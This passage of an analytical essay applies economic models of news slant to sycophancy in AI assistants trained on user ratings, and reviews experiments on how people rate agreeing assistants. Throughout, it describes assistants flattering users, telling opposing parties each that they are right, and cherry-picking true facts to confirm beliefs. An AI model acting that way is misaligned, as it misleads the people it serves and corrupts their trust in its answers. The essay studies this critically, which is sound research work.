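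Partisans opened nearly as many articles from the other side as from their own, which they would have little reason to do if they mainly wanted to enjoy agreement. This is closer to the 2025 model, in which people can read widely and still trust only the sources that match their own reasoning. Gallup and the Knight Foundation suggest other motives too, such as curiosity about what opponents are saying or wanting to be ready to argue with them.

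NewsLens also made balanced reading unusually easy by showing articles from every outlet side by side. In everyday life people have to seek out an outlet, and in the survey by Shearer and colleagues, 57% of Republicans regularly got news from Fox and 20% from CNN. NewsLens users opened fewer than one in twenty of the articles they saw, so their choices may reflect which headlines caught their eye more than where they would go for news.

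Users' sharing behavior is the strongest sign of something other than inference. When users could see the outlets' names, they were more than twice as likely to share an article they had opened if it came from a sympathetic outlet. When the names were hidden, there was no clear difference, even though users still rated the sympathetic articles higher. If people shared articles only because they thought the reporting was good, some difference should have remained. Sharing an article from a well-known outlet also shows friends which side a person is on. However, people might reasonably feel safer passing on work from an outlet they trust, so the result does not rule out inference.

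Other ratings suggest that partisans share some standards. An article's average rating from other users predicted any one user's rating well, even when the outlet's name was visible. Users also rated an article's overall quality higher if it covered the topic in a way that mattered to them, including when it came from an adversarial outlet, a result that fits delegation.

### Agreement about the main events

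Partisans who disagree about outlets mostly agree about which major events took place. Angelucci and Prat tested about 15,000 participants on true and fake news across 11 monthly surveys. Each month, a panel of journalists picked the three most important stories about the federal government from Reuters reports. The false stories came from the fact-checking website Snopes or from the journalists, who made up plausible ones. Participants earned money for distinguishing the true stories from the false ones.

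Given a typical pair of stories, 82% of people would choose the true one. Partisans were only about 2 percentage points more likely to choose the true story when it reflected well on their party than when it reflected badly. Age, education, sex, income and ethnicity mattered far more. An older, college-educated white man with a high income was 18 points more likely to identify the true story than someone who differed from him in all five respects.

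Two points is much smaller than the 37-point gap in trust in CNN, which 58% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans trust. If people accepted or rejected reports mainly by party, whether from inference or from taste, a story's fit with their party should have made a larger difference. One likely reason it didn't is that many outlets cover a major event, so people hear about it from a source they trust. The payments may also have led some people to set aside their party loyalty.

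The quizzes covered only the largest stories, and Angelucci and Prat stress that the quizzes measured whether people knew the facts, not how they interpreted them. Outlets often slant a story without changing the basic facts. Fox News, the *New York Times* and Al Jazeera all reported the American army's figure of 54 dead in the battle of Samarra. Readers of different outlets could all have answered a quiz question about that figure and still disagreed about whom the soldiers had killed.

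## What the models predict for AI assistants rated by their users

In the 2006 model, a newspaper slants its stories because readers who cannot check them judge them by their own beliefs. Developers train AI assistants on ratings from people who often cannot check the answers either. If the same reasoning holds, this training will produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, even when every rater wants the truth.

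### From newspaper to assistant

A tenant is 70% sure that her landlord must return her deposit (answer R) and says so in her question. The alternative is that the landlord may keep it (answer L). The assistant's evidence, which comes from its training and any documents it looks up, is right 80% of the time, and here it supports L. The tenant thinks there is a 30% chance that the assistant has fully reliable information on such a question.

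Hörner and Onuchic have published part of this translation. Their expert becomes a "grounded" system, which has the source, data or tool the question calls for, and their quack becomes a system that lacks it but can still produce a plausible answer. But they discuss the 2006 model in connection with news, so applying its rate of slant and its verification to assistants is an inference, as are the resulting figures.

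| In the 2006 model | For an assistant | Status of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's prior (θ) | How sure the user is before she asks | Published, in several models of sycophancy |
| Evidence, right with probability π | What the assistant's training and documents point to | Published in part, by Hörner and Onuchic |
| High-quality outlet (probability λ) | An assistant with reliable information on the question | Published, as the grounded system |
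| Income from reputation | Ratings, which training turns into rewards | Published |
| Verification (μ) | The rater knows the truth by the time she rates | Inference |
| Slant (σ) | How often the assistant gives the user's answer when its evidence points the other way | Inference |

The argument applies to an assistant even if it doesn't decide what to say the way a newspaper decides what to print, because training makes highly rated answers more common, whatever the raters' reasons for liking them.

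### Raters who never adjust

Suppose raters always assume the assistant's answers are honest, whatever it does. If the tenant's rating equals the probability she assigns to the assistant being reliable, the calculation is the same as for a newspaper with a trusting reader. Siding with her then earns the assistant a higher rating whenever μ is below about 0.26.

An assistant trained to maximise such ratings always sides with the user below the threshold and always follows its evidence above it. The next table compares these raters with raters who know the rate of slant and allow for it, as readers do in the 2006 model. The table assumes that the assistant's information is not fully reliable.

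| Chance that the rater knows the truth (μ) | Slant if raters never adjust | Correct when L is true | Slant if raters allow for it | Correct when L is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 80% | 0 | 80% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 0% | 6% | 75% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 0% | 14% | 69% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 21% | 63% |

The threshold is the same for raters who allow for slant and raters who don't, because at that point there is no slant to allow for. Below the threshold, only raters who allow for slant limit it. A tenant who never allows for it becomes 93% sure of something she was 70% sure of before, even though an assistant that always agrees gives her no information.

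These figures assume that the assistant starts with no opinion. A language model learns from human writing, so it may well start leaning the way its users do. If it starts 70% sure of R, the threshold rises to 0.44.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed sycophancy and restricted the assistant to practical tasks. People who stop asking for an assistant's opinions also stop rating them, so the remaining ratings may come from more trusting users.

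Even suspicious raters cannot react during a round of training. The assistant is scored on ratings predicted from those already collected, so within that round the predicted ratings are like those of raters who never adjust.

Raters could adjust between rounds, but they might overshoot. Suppose the first round produces an assistant that always agrees, and the next raters know it. They would rate an answer of R at 0.23 and an answer of L at 1.00, since only a reliable assistant would contradict them. A second round of equally strong training would then produce an assistant that always contradicts the user, even when its evidence supports her. Smaller training steps, with new ratings after each, would be more likely to settle near 21%.

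Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, also derive cycles, but from a mistake by the assistant. They model the assistant as a learner that adopts whichever account of the world best fits the responses its answers have received, then gives the answer that account favours. If none of the accounts available to it separates approval from accuracy, it treats approval as a sign of accuracy. Depending on how the rewards are set, it then settles into sycophancy or keeps switching between sycophantic and honest answers.

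Xu and colleagues conclude that developers cannot rely on larger rewards for honesty and must change what the assistant can believe. Their conclusion assumes that the assistant is a learner that chooses the best answer given its beliefs, which is a strong idealisation. In the 2006 model, a normal outlet knows when it is misreporting, and better verification is enough to stop the misreporting.

### What a rating measures

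Readers in the 2006 model judge the source, but a user who clicks thumbs-up may be judging the answer. If the tenant expects honesty, she thinks an answer of R is 93% likely to be right and an answer of L is 72% likely to be right. That gap is almost three times as wide as the gap in the assistant's reputation, which is 0.33 after R and 0.25 after L. But the penalty for an exposed error grows in the same proportion, so the threshold stays at 0.26.

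When raters allow for slant, it matters whether they rate the answer or the source. With μ close to zero, slant reaches about 66% if they rate the answer and 21% if they rate the source. When they rate the answer, an assistant without reliable information is right only 28% of the time when L is true. Someone who suspects flattery may think less of the assistant but still think its answer is probably right, because she already believed it. The managers in Brandenburger and Polak's model face the same lack of restraint on slant.

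Developers often show raters two answers side by side. If one says R, the other says L, and the tenant can check neither, she can judge their conclusions only by her prior. If she always picks the answer she thinks is more likely, L wins more often than R only when μ exceeds 0.62. If she picks each answer with the probability she gives it of being true, the threshold is 0.40. Both thresholds are well above the 0.26 for an answer rated alone, because an answer shown alone is some evidence for its own conclusion.

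Hörner and Onuchic are more hopeful about comparisons, because a rater can keep the informed system truthful by favouring the less expected answer in a tie. But they find that pandering returns if each system's reward depends directly on how likely the rater thinks it is to be the informed one, since two plausible answers then earn the same reward.

Their result requires one of the two systems to have better information than the other. When a developer draws both answers from the same assistant, neither comes from a better-informed system. Also, nothing in the rater's task leads her to favour the less expected answer in a tie.

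Their model also predicts that more knowledgeable users will learn more from the same pair of systems. On their scale from −1 to 1, a user whose hunch is never off by more than 0.25 ends up certain of the truth 77% of the time, compared with 33% for a user whose hunch can be off by as much as 1. However, average squared error falls more for less knowledgeable users.

### How training enlarges a small preference

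Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics of training on ratings, which developers call RLHF. A reward model gives each answer a score such that, in the standard version, the difference between two scores is the log odds that a rater prefers the first. Training then favours answers with high scores but penalises the assistant for moving far from its original behaviour. If all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections another, the best possible outcome of training is

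new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(k × score gap)

Here the score gap is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting, and k is the strength of training.

Suppose the original assistant agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. The score gap is then log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Training raises agreement to 27% with k = 1, 65% with k = 5 and 94% with k = 10. If raters preferred the correction 60% of the time, training with k = 5 would cut agreement to 3%. A mild preference among raters, in either direction, can therefore produce a large change in how often the assistant agrees with false claims.

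It has less effect when the original assistant is sure of its answer. An assistant that originally agrees with a false claim 1% of the time does so 7% of the time at k = 5. This suggests that answers about well-established facts should change less than answers to questions on which the assistant is already unsure.

Real answers of the same kind get different scores, so average scores can wrongly predict how training will change agreement. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99 in 100 agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining one scores 3. Corrections score far higher on average, and weak training (k = 1) cuts agreement from 20% to 10%. But strong training favors the rare answers with the highest scores, and at k = 3 agreement rises to 51%. A developer who tested only the average score, or only a lightly trained assistant, would miss this rise.

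The same property can help honest answers. Suppose 90% of corrections are ordinary and 10% are very convincing. Agreeing answers win 60% of comparisons with the ordinary corrections and 1% of comparisons with the very convincing ones, or 54% overall. But the reward model uses log odds, which give great weight to lopsided results, so it scores corrections higher on average and light training reduces agreement.

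Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers to these questions made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers. On the remaining questions, picking answers this way made sycophancy less common. Corrections therefore scored higher on most questions, which is a milder result than the central calculation suggests, although these questions had known answers.

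Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the score of agreeing answers. In the 60% example, the penalty is 0.41 and holds agreement at the original 20%. They prove that this correction is the smallest change to the trained assistant that keeps sycophancy from rising. But the penalty applies only where the user is wrong, so a developer has to know which users are wrong, and that information was missing in the first place.

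### Private answers

Suppose half the people who ask about deposits are tenants who are 70% sure of R, and half are landlords who are 70% sure of L. In the 2006 model, a newspaper with this audience has to be honest because it prints one report for everyone. An assistant can tell tenants R and landlords L, and earn 0.33 from both.

An assistant that tailored its answers to a tenant and a landlord could lose more than it gained if the two compared them. A reliable assistant would never give contradictory answers, so the contradiction would reduce this assistant's reputation to zero with both users, even if neither ever learned the law. With the same numbers and raters who expect honesty, tailoring stops benefiting the assistant once about one user in nine compares answers with someone on the other side before rating. Few users do this, because conversations are private and users usually rate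 answers immediately. A tenant can run the same check alone by asking again in a new conversation as if she were the landlord.

Who rates the answers also matters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because she shares any misconception in it. Paid raters who judge other people's questions are more like a mixed audience. If they disagree about deposits, their opinions will partly cancel out. But this would not reduce sycophancy if they favoured an answer because it seemed kind to the person asking, which is the other explanation Shapira and colleagues consider.

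Tailoring also weakens the case that a monopolist stays neutral. In the 2025 model, a single outlet's neutrality depends on everyone getting the same product. If one company's assistant could give conservatives and liberals each the slant they trust most, trust in both groups would rise from 0.89 to 1 in the earlier example. Disagreement between the groups would rise from zero to 0.20, so a single provider would divide its users as much as competing outlets do.

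The same holds if users enjoy agreement. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, a monopoly newspaper slants its reports toward the middle of its readers' beliefs, but if it could print a separate edition for each reader, it would slant each edition toward that reader's beliefs. Neither model deals with tailored reports, so both conclusions are extrapolations. They also assume that the assistant can tell what each user thinks, which is easy when she states her view and harder when she asks a neutral question.

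### Questions that users can and cannot check

An AI assistant's answers vary more than most newspapers' stories in how easy they are to check. A programmer can run the code she asked for and see within seconds whether it fails. The tenant could look up the law, or wait months for a court to decide. A user who asks whether a tax cut helped the economy may never find out. By the 2006 model's logic, ratings should produce honest answers about the code and slanted ones about the tax cut.

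The timing of the rating matters as much as the subject. A newspaper's reputation can recover when the truth emerges a year later, provided its readers still buy newspapers, but a thumbs-up given straight after an answer reflects only what the user knew then. If the programmer rates the code before she runs it, μ is low for her as well. What she learns later can still affect whether she renews her subscription, so subscription income may depend more on accuracy than ratings do.

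Shapira and colleagues similarly distinguish ratings from rewards based on an objective check. If a check rewards a wrong answer, it has a design flaw that can be fixed, but high ratings for a wrong answer may accurately reflect what raters prefer.

Training on one kind of question may affect how an assistant answers the other. In the 2006 model, an outlet can slant its foreign news while reporting the weather honestly. But Shapira and colleagues note that a reward model can learn a general rule that agreement is good. After learning this rule from political questions, it might also reward an assistant for agreeing with a user's mistaken belief about her code. Training on checked answers could equally make the assistant more honest on questions that nobody can check. The economic models do not show which effect is stronger.

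### Whether evidence solves the problem

Unlike the newspaper in the 2006 model, an assistant can show its evidence. The tenant can ask which law applies and read the passage herself. If she can understand the passage, reading it is a form of verification and raises μ.

It works less well when the assistant selects the evidence. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate a user who discusses the safety of vaccines with an assistant for 100 rounds. Vaccines are safe, but she starts out 50% sure. Each round has three steps:

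1. She says that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, choosing at random in proportion to her current belief.
2. The assistant finds two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to safety and a 40% chance of pointing to danger.
3. It mentions one of them, and she updates by Bayes' rule.

An impartial assistant picks a fact at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever fact best supports what the user has just said. In one version of the model, the sycophantic assistant can invent facts, and in another it can mention only true ones.

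Even the truthful version can mislead her. If she says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial assistant mentions a fact that points to danger 40% of the time. A sycophantic one mentions such a fact whenever at least one of its two facts points that way, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). She treats each such fact as 1.5-to-1 evidence of danger because she thinks the assistant chose it at random. As long as she keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous, true facts will, on average, make her more confident that they are.

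With more facts to choose from, the assistant can almost always give her one that supports her view. If it had ten, at least one would point to danger 99% of the time. A user who knew that it was choosing this way would learn almost nothing from a supporting fact. A contradicting fact would be 58-to-1 evidence against her view, because it would mean that none of the ten supported it.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of several rates of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous. This almost never happened with an impartial assistant. It happened in half the conversations when the assistant always flattered the user, inventing facts where necessary, and the user believed it was impartial. When the assistant could state only true facts, the outcome was rarer but still became more common as sycophancy increased.

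Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the assistant may be sycophantic and uses its replies to estimate how often it flatters her. She reached false certainty much less often. When the assistant could invent facts, her risk was higher than with an impartial assistant if it flattered her in 10 to 50% of rounds. The risk fell at higher rates because constant flattery was easy to detect. An assistant limited to true facts misled this user more often than one that could invent them. They suggest that selected truths leave fewer signs of flattery.

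So suspicion protects this user, but less than it protects readers in the 2006 model, because they know the rate of slant and she has to estimate it from conversations in which she never learns the truth.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reaches a similar result for a user who is trying to discover a pattern. If the assistant supplies examples that fit her guess and she treats them as a fair sample, she becomes more confident in it without getting closer to the truth.

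Both models leave out much of what real answers contain. The simulated assistant mentions one fact at a time, but a real one may list several considerations on each side, and even a slanted list can include something the user had not thought of. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which talking to a sycophantic chatbot still made people's behaviour less polarised on average.

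### Buyers who test, and raters who like good writing

Another objection is that buyers can measure accuracy themselves. A company, for example, can try several assistants on problems whose answers it knows. *A Market for Accuracy* (2025) models providers whose users choose whichever one is accurate on their own requests. It presents this as a simplification of what happens over time, as providers gain reputations and users learn from one another and find out who was right. Those processes work well for code or sales forecasts, but much less well for questions where people seldom learn the truth.

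Individual users may not test an assistant's answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people said they were more likely to return to a sycophantic assistant, so repeat use can reward agreement just as ratings do.

Buyers' tests can also fail if the assistant can recognise the kind of question they cover, because training can then make it accurate on those questions and leave it slanted on the rest. A developer could instead pick contested questions at random, pay experts to establish the answers, and reward the assistant for correctness on those questions. With the central numbers, checking about 26% of questions would be enough, or 44% if the assistant shares its users' opinions. This would be expensive, and impossible for questions that experts cannot settle.

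Users also reward clarity, tone and completeness, which the models leave out. If these decide many comparisons, agreement has less influence. Suppose style alone decides half of comparisons, with neither side having an advantage, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of the others. The agreeing answer then wins 55% of all comparisons, and training with k = 5 still raises agreement from 20%, but to 41% instead of 65%. Stronger training would make up the difference.

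Style could reverse the effect only if corrections were better written than agreeing answers. As *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out, an assistant can be supportive and still offer criticism, and a tactful correction may well be rated above a clumsy endorsement. But training on ratings improves the style of corrections and endorsements alike. Once they are equally tactful and clear, a rater who cannot check either answer has to choose by her own opinion of which is right.

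## Experiments on how users rate assistants that agree with them

The models predict that people who cannot check an answer will rate an assistant higher if it agrees with them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain come close to testing this. They made four assistants from one language model, GPT-5.4-mini. They gave the baseline assistant no special instructions and told the "objective" one to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. They told the "soft" sycophantic assistant to look for reasons why the user might be right and to criticise gently, and the "hard" one to agree with the user even when the facts contradicted them.

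Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on two standard sets of test questions. They asked the first set neutrally, while on the second a user repeatedly challenged the assistant's answer and argued for a different one. To measure approval, they had 200 people each talk with one of the assistants about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and then rate the assistant on five-point scales.

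| Assistant | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after pressure from the user | Rated respect, compared with objective | Rated satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | – | – |
| Baseline | 54% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft sycophantic | 54% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard sycophantic | 54% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The instructions barely changed the assistants' accuracy on neutral questions, but they greatly changed how well the assistants stood by a correct answer. People least liked the assistant that did this best, and they trusted it 0.52 points less than the baseline (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78).

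The policy questions have no agreed answer, so people were not choosing wrong answers over right ones. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on other questions. In the 2006 model, agreement should help an assistant most when μ is close to zero, as it was for everything people rated. The model also predicts that people who infer accuracy from agreement will trust an assistant less when it disagrees with them. But that inference doesn't explain why they found the objective assistant less respectful, and respect showed the largest gap. The instructions changed tone along with agreement, so people may have disliked the way the objective assistant disagreed. Naveed and Fain say they cannot separate the two.

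Users did not rate the sycophantic assistants detectably higher than the baseline, which already agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80% of the time on three other test sets. But with only about fifty people per assistant, the study could easily have missed a quarter-point difference in ratings. Such a difference could matter because training can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour.

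Naveed and Fain also described 1,591 personal conflicts to each assistant twice, once from each side. The hard sycophantic assistant told both sides that they were not at fault in 63% of the conflicts, while the baseline did so in 25% and the objective assistant in 19%. A tenant and a landlord in a dispute could often have discovered that the hard sycophantic assistant had sided with both of them by comparing their conversations.

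The objective assistant's accuracy brought its users little visible benefit. People changed their opinions in 36 to 39% of discussions, whichever assistant they had. In a second experiment, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them after an assistant's comments. Those with the objective assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those with the soft sycophantic one, but an AI grader found no clear difference in the quality of the final emails. Complaints about the wrong headphones or a noisy neighbour may be too easy to write for honest criticism to matter much.

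### Approval and disapproval of people's own conduct

Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues separated agreement from tone in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, *Science*, March 2026). In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o's replies had supported the writer. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the writer's conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat their conduct as either justified or unjustified.

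The next table gives the effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| Outcome | First imagined dispute (804 people) | Second imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
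| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote a warm version and a machine-like version of each reply. Tone did not clearly affect how right people felt or how highly they rated the reply, though agreement added less to their trust in the assistant's integrity when the reply was warm. So people did not prefer the approving replies just because they were friendlier.

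However, Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with outright disapproval, so the gap in ratings may be a penalty for telling people they behaved badly as much as a reward for agreeing with them. They left out neutral replies because people often read these as mild approval.

The results are equally consistent with people inferring accuracy from agreement and with people enjoying approval. Participants trusted the adviser's ability more when it agreed with them, as inference predicts, but people who enjoy approval may also speak well of whoever gave it. The strength of people's initial opinions could help separate the two explanations, since inference predicts that the people most confident in their opinions will lower their ratings most when the adviser disapproves. But participants rated their own conduct only after reading the reply or finishing the conversation, which had already influenced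 them.

Many participants also seem not to have noticed that the assistant was simply siding with them, and called it "objective", "fair" and "honest". According to the 2025 preprint, people who talked to the approving assistant mentioned objectivity about as often as those who talked to the disapproving one. In the second experiment, approval changed people's judgments more when they considered the adviser objective. This fits the models, in which agreement is evidence of quality only if the reader believes the source reports honestly.

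### Feeling understood and getting useful advice

A neutral comparison makes it easier to tell enjoyment from inference. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used an assistant that offered several perspectives without taking a side. They had 391 people discuss a personal situation with either this assistant or a sycophantic one and then rate the support they received. Compared with the neutral assistant, the sycophantic one scored:

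- 0.73 standard deviations higher for recognising the person's strengths
- 0.54 higher for understanding and care
- 0.39 higher for giving confidence about what to do next
- 0.07 higher for practical advice and new perspectives, a difference that could easily be chance

If agreement had convinced people that the assistant was better informed, they should have valued its information more. Instead, they mostly felt better about themselves and their decisions. This favours enjoyment over inference as the explanation, though less strongly than it may seem, because the neutral assistant took no side and so never disagreed with anyone. In the bypass example, agreement raises the newspaper's reputation only about half as much as disagreement lowers it, so comparing an agreeing source with a neutral one should show only about a third of the effect of inference that comparing it with an opposing one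 would.

Another 500 people tried three assistants in turn without knowing which was which. One was sycophantic, one was neutral, and one challenged their views. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant. These people were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to praise its objectivity.

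Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called the sycophantic assistant objective, but they had seen only one assistant. Comparing assistants may help people notice sycophancy, but most people in this experiment still preferred the sycophantic one.

The preference also persists with repeated use. The longest of these experiments divided 1,364 people into four groups, one for each kind of assistant and one that used none. Those with an assistant had up to 12 conversations over three weeks. Many of the topics involved doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. People with the sycophantic assistant consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt more understood than those with the neutral one. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the assistant remembered nothing between conversations.

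Over these three weeks, users showed no sign of growing suspicious of the agreement, unlike readers in the 2006 model, and were closer to the raters who never adjust.

By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. The gap between their inclination to turn to the assistant and to friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people with the neutral assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that feeling understood accounts for 59% of this difference and the perceived helpfulness of the conversations for 48%. These shares overlap, and the researchers did not assign the feelings at random, so the estimates are better evidence of what accompanied the preference than of what caused it. People with the sycophantic assistant were no surer of their views than those with the neutral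 one, which is again evidence against inference as the explanation. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70).

### Growing surer without learning

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths study how agreement affects a user's beliefs, not how users rate the assistant. In their Bayesian argument, a user tells an assistant her current guess and receives an example in return. An impartial assistant draws the example from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one, without her knowledge, draws it from the world as it would be if her guess were right.

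Suppose a user is 70% sure that a bus route is bad, meaning that 80% of its buses run late. Otherwise it is good, and only 20% run late. She tells the assistant which she believes and asks about one past journey. If the bus was late, she becomes 90% sure that the route is bad, and if it was on time, she drops to 37%. Now suppose the route is in fact good:

- An impartial assistant picks a journey at random, so it reports a late bus 20% of the time. On average, her belief that the route is bad falls from 70% to 48%.
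- If she says the route is bad, a sycophantic assistant reports a late bus 80% of the time. On average, her belief rises from 70% to 80%.

Batista and Griffiths assume that users state their guesses in proportion to how likely they think them. In that case 70% of users like her would say "bad" and move to 80% on average, while 30% would say "good" and move to 48%. The average over all of them is still 70%. In general,

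average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

where h is any hypothesis, d₀ is what the user knew at the start and d₁ is the assistant's example. As a group, users learn nothing from the examples, whatever the truth is. But an individual who keeps receiving examples that fit her first guess becomes more and more certain of it. She need not enjoy agreement or make any mistake in her arithmetic. Her only error is to treat the examples as a fair sample.

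Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them. The rule was simply that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increasing by two". In each of three rounds they stated a guess and said how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. After the first and second rounds, an assistant based on GPT-5.1 gave them another set of numbers that fitted the rule. The researchers varied how it chose the set:

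| How the assistant chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| No instruction, but told to flatter the person | 11.8% | not given |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

An assistant given no instruction about which examples to show misled people about as much as one told to confirm their guesses. Random examples led to five times as many discoveries. The planned comparison between confirming and contradicting examples was less conclusive. The difference in discoveries could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but the difference in confidence was large and clear.

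Random examples helped people see that they were wrong more than they helped them find the rule, which about 70% of the people who saw the examples still missed. In this group, 16% left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the assistant confirmed. If people leave when an assistant keeps proving them wrong, its developer also loses their ratings.

The harm came from which examples people saw. Flattery does not seem to have caused it, since people with the flattering assistant found the rule at least as often as those with the uninstructed one. The puzzle had low stakes and nothing to do with anyone's politics or self-image, so people had little reason to want their guess to be right. They became overconfident because they could not tell that the examples were one-sided.

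### When users can see the result

The 2006 model implies that users should rate an assistant lower for agreeing with their mistakes if they can see the effects of those mistakes. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students with a basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two programs that make predictions from data, each with four planted errors. The students used a different assistant for each program, one that went along with their misconceptions and one that corrected them. When a student had no misconception, the two assistants behaved alike. The students could see the effects of their mistakes because they could run the program at any time and check several measures of how well it worked.

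Participants achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average with the corrective assistant and 5% with the sycophantic one, which is indistinguishable from none. Yet they rated the two about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment.

The students did notice some of the difference in results. They felt they had improved the program more with the corrective assistant and gave it more credit for suggesting alternatives. But many blamed themselves for what went wrong, and one thought the sycophantic assistant had done badly because of poorly informed questions. These students could learn from a low score only that the program still had errors, not that the assistant had been wrong to agree with them, so the score was not verification in the model's sense. Bo and colleagues also let the students decide which measure of performance mattered. So even in programming, where answers are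 easier to check than in most subjects, μ may be lower than it looks.

One student reasoned as the bypass reader does. The student did not believe that the program was overfitting, which means following its training examples too closely to work well on new ones. When the corrective assistant rightly said that it was, the student ignored the advice and later gave the assistant a low rating for reliability, still believing that it had been mistaken.

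The students did not rate the sycophantic assistant higher, unlike participants in the experiments on policy and personal advice. They wanted a working program, and their self-image was less at stake. But with 24 people, the experiment could have detected only a large preference.

### Whether users notice sycophancy

After the task, Bo and colleagues asked the students whether the two assistants had differed. Only 7 of the 24 described a difference related to agreement, such as one assistant reinforcing their ideas. Five described another kind of difference, such as formatting, and 12 saw no difference.

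People recognise sycophancy much better when asked about it directly. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones. The difference was 2.17 standard deviations for uncritical agreement and 1.85 for fawning. The conversations concerned personal and moral matters, where flattery may be easier to spot than in advice about code. The students in the other study had a harder task, because they could recognise unjustified agreement only if they knew they were mistaken.

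People have a similar blind spot in political conversations. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots left people with more extreme and more certain views. Disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

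The 2025 model predicts this result for anyone who assumes her own reasoning is unbiased, because a source that shares her bias then looks fair to her. She would be right that the disagreeable chatbots are biased, since they were built to oppose her. But she would be wrong to think the sycophantic ones are fair, because they give people on the other side the opposite impression of the issue.

Rathje and colleagues also found that the chatbots made people more certain by presenting facts from one side, while people enjoyed the conversations because the chatbots validated them. Enjoyment and mistaken inference therefore had separate causes. The number puzzle fits this pattern, since the choice of examples changed people's confidence, while flattery alone did no visible damage. An assistant that stayed warm but gave facts from both sides might keep much of its appeal without making people overconfident.

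### Accepting correction without liking it

People do accept corrections from assistants. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that conversations with an AI lastingly weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the corrective assistant helped students correct their mistaken beliefs, while the sycophantic one did not. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of participants who had received disapproval from the assistant apologised or admitted fault when writing to the other person in their dispute, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

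These results are evidence against the idea that people simply reject whatever contradicts them. But they do not show that honest assistants earn good ratings, since the bypass reader also marks down a newspaper that persuades her. The group that apologised more often after a disapproving reply also gave lower ratings for quality and trust. Naveed and Fain's objective assistant made people less confident in 14% of discussions, compared with 4% for the baseline, and it also had the lowest ratings. An assistant can change a user's mind and lose her approval in the same conversation, and training on ratings takes account only of the approval.

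### An experiment on priors and verification

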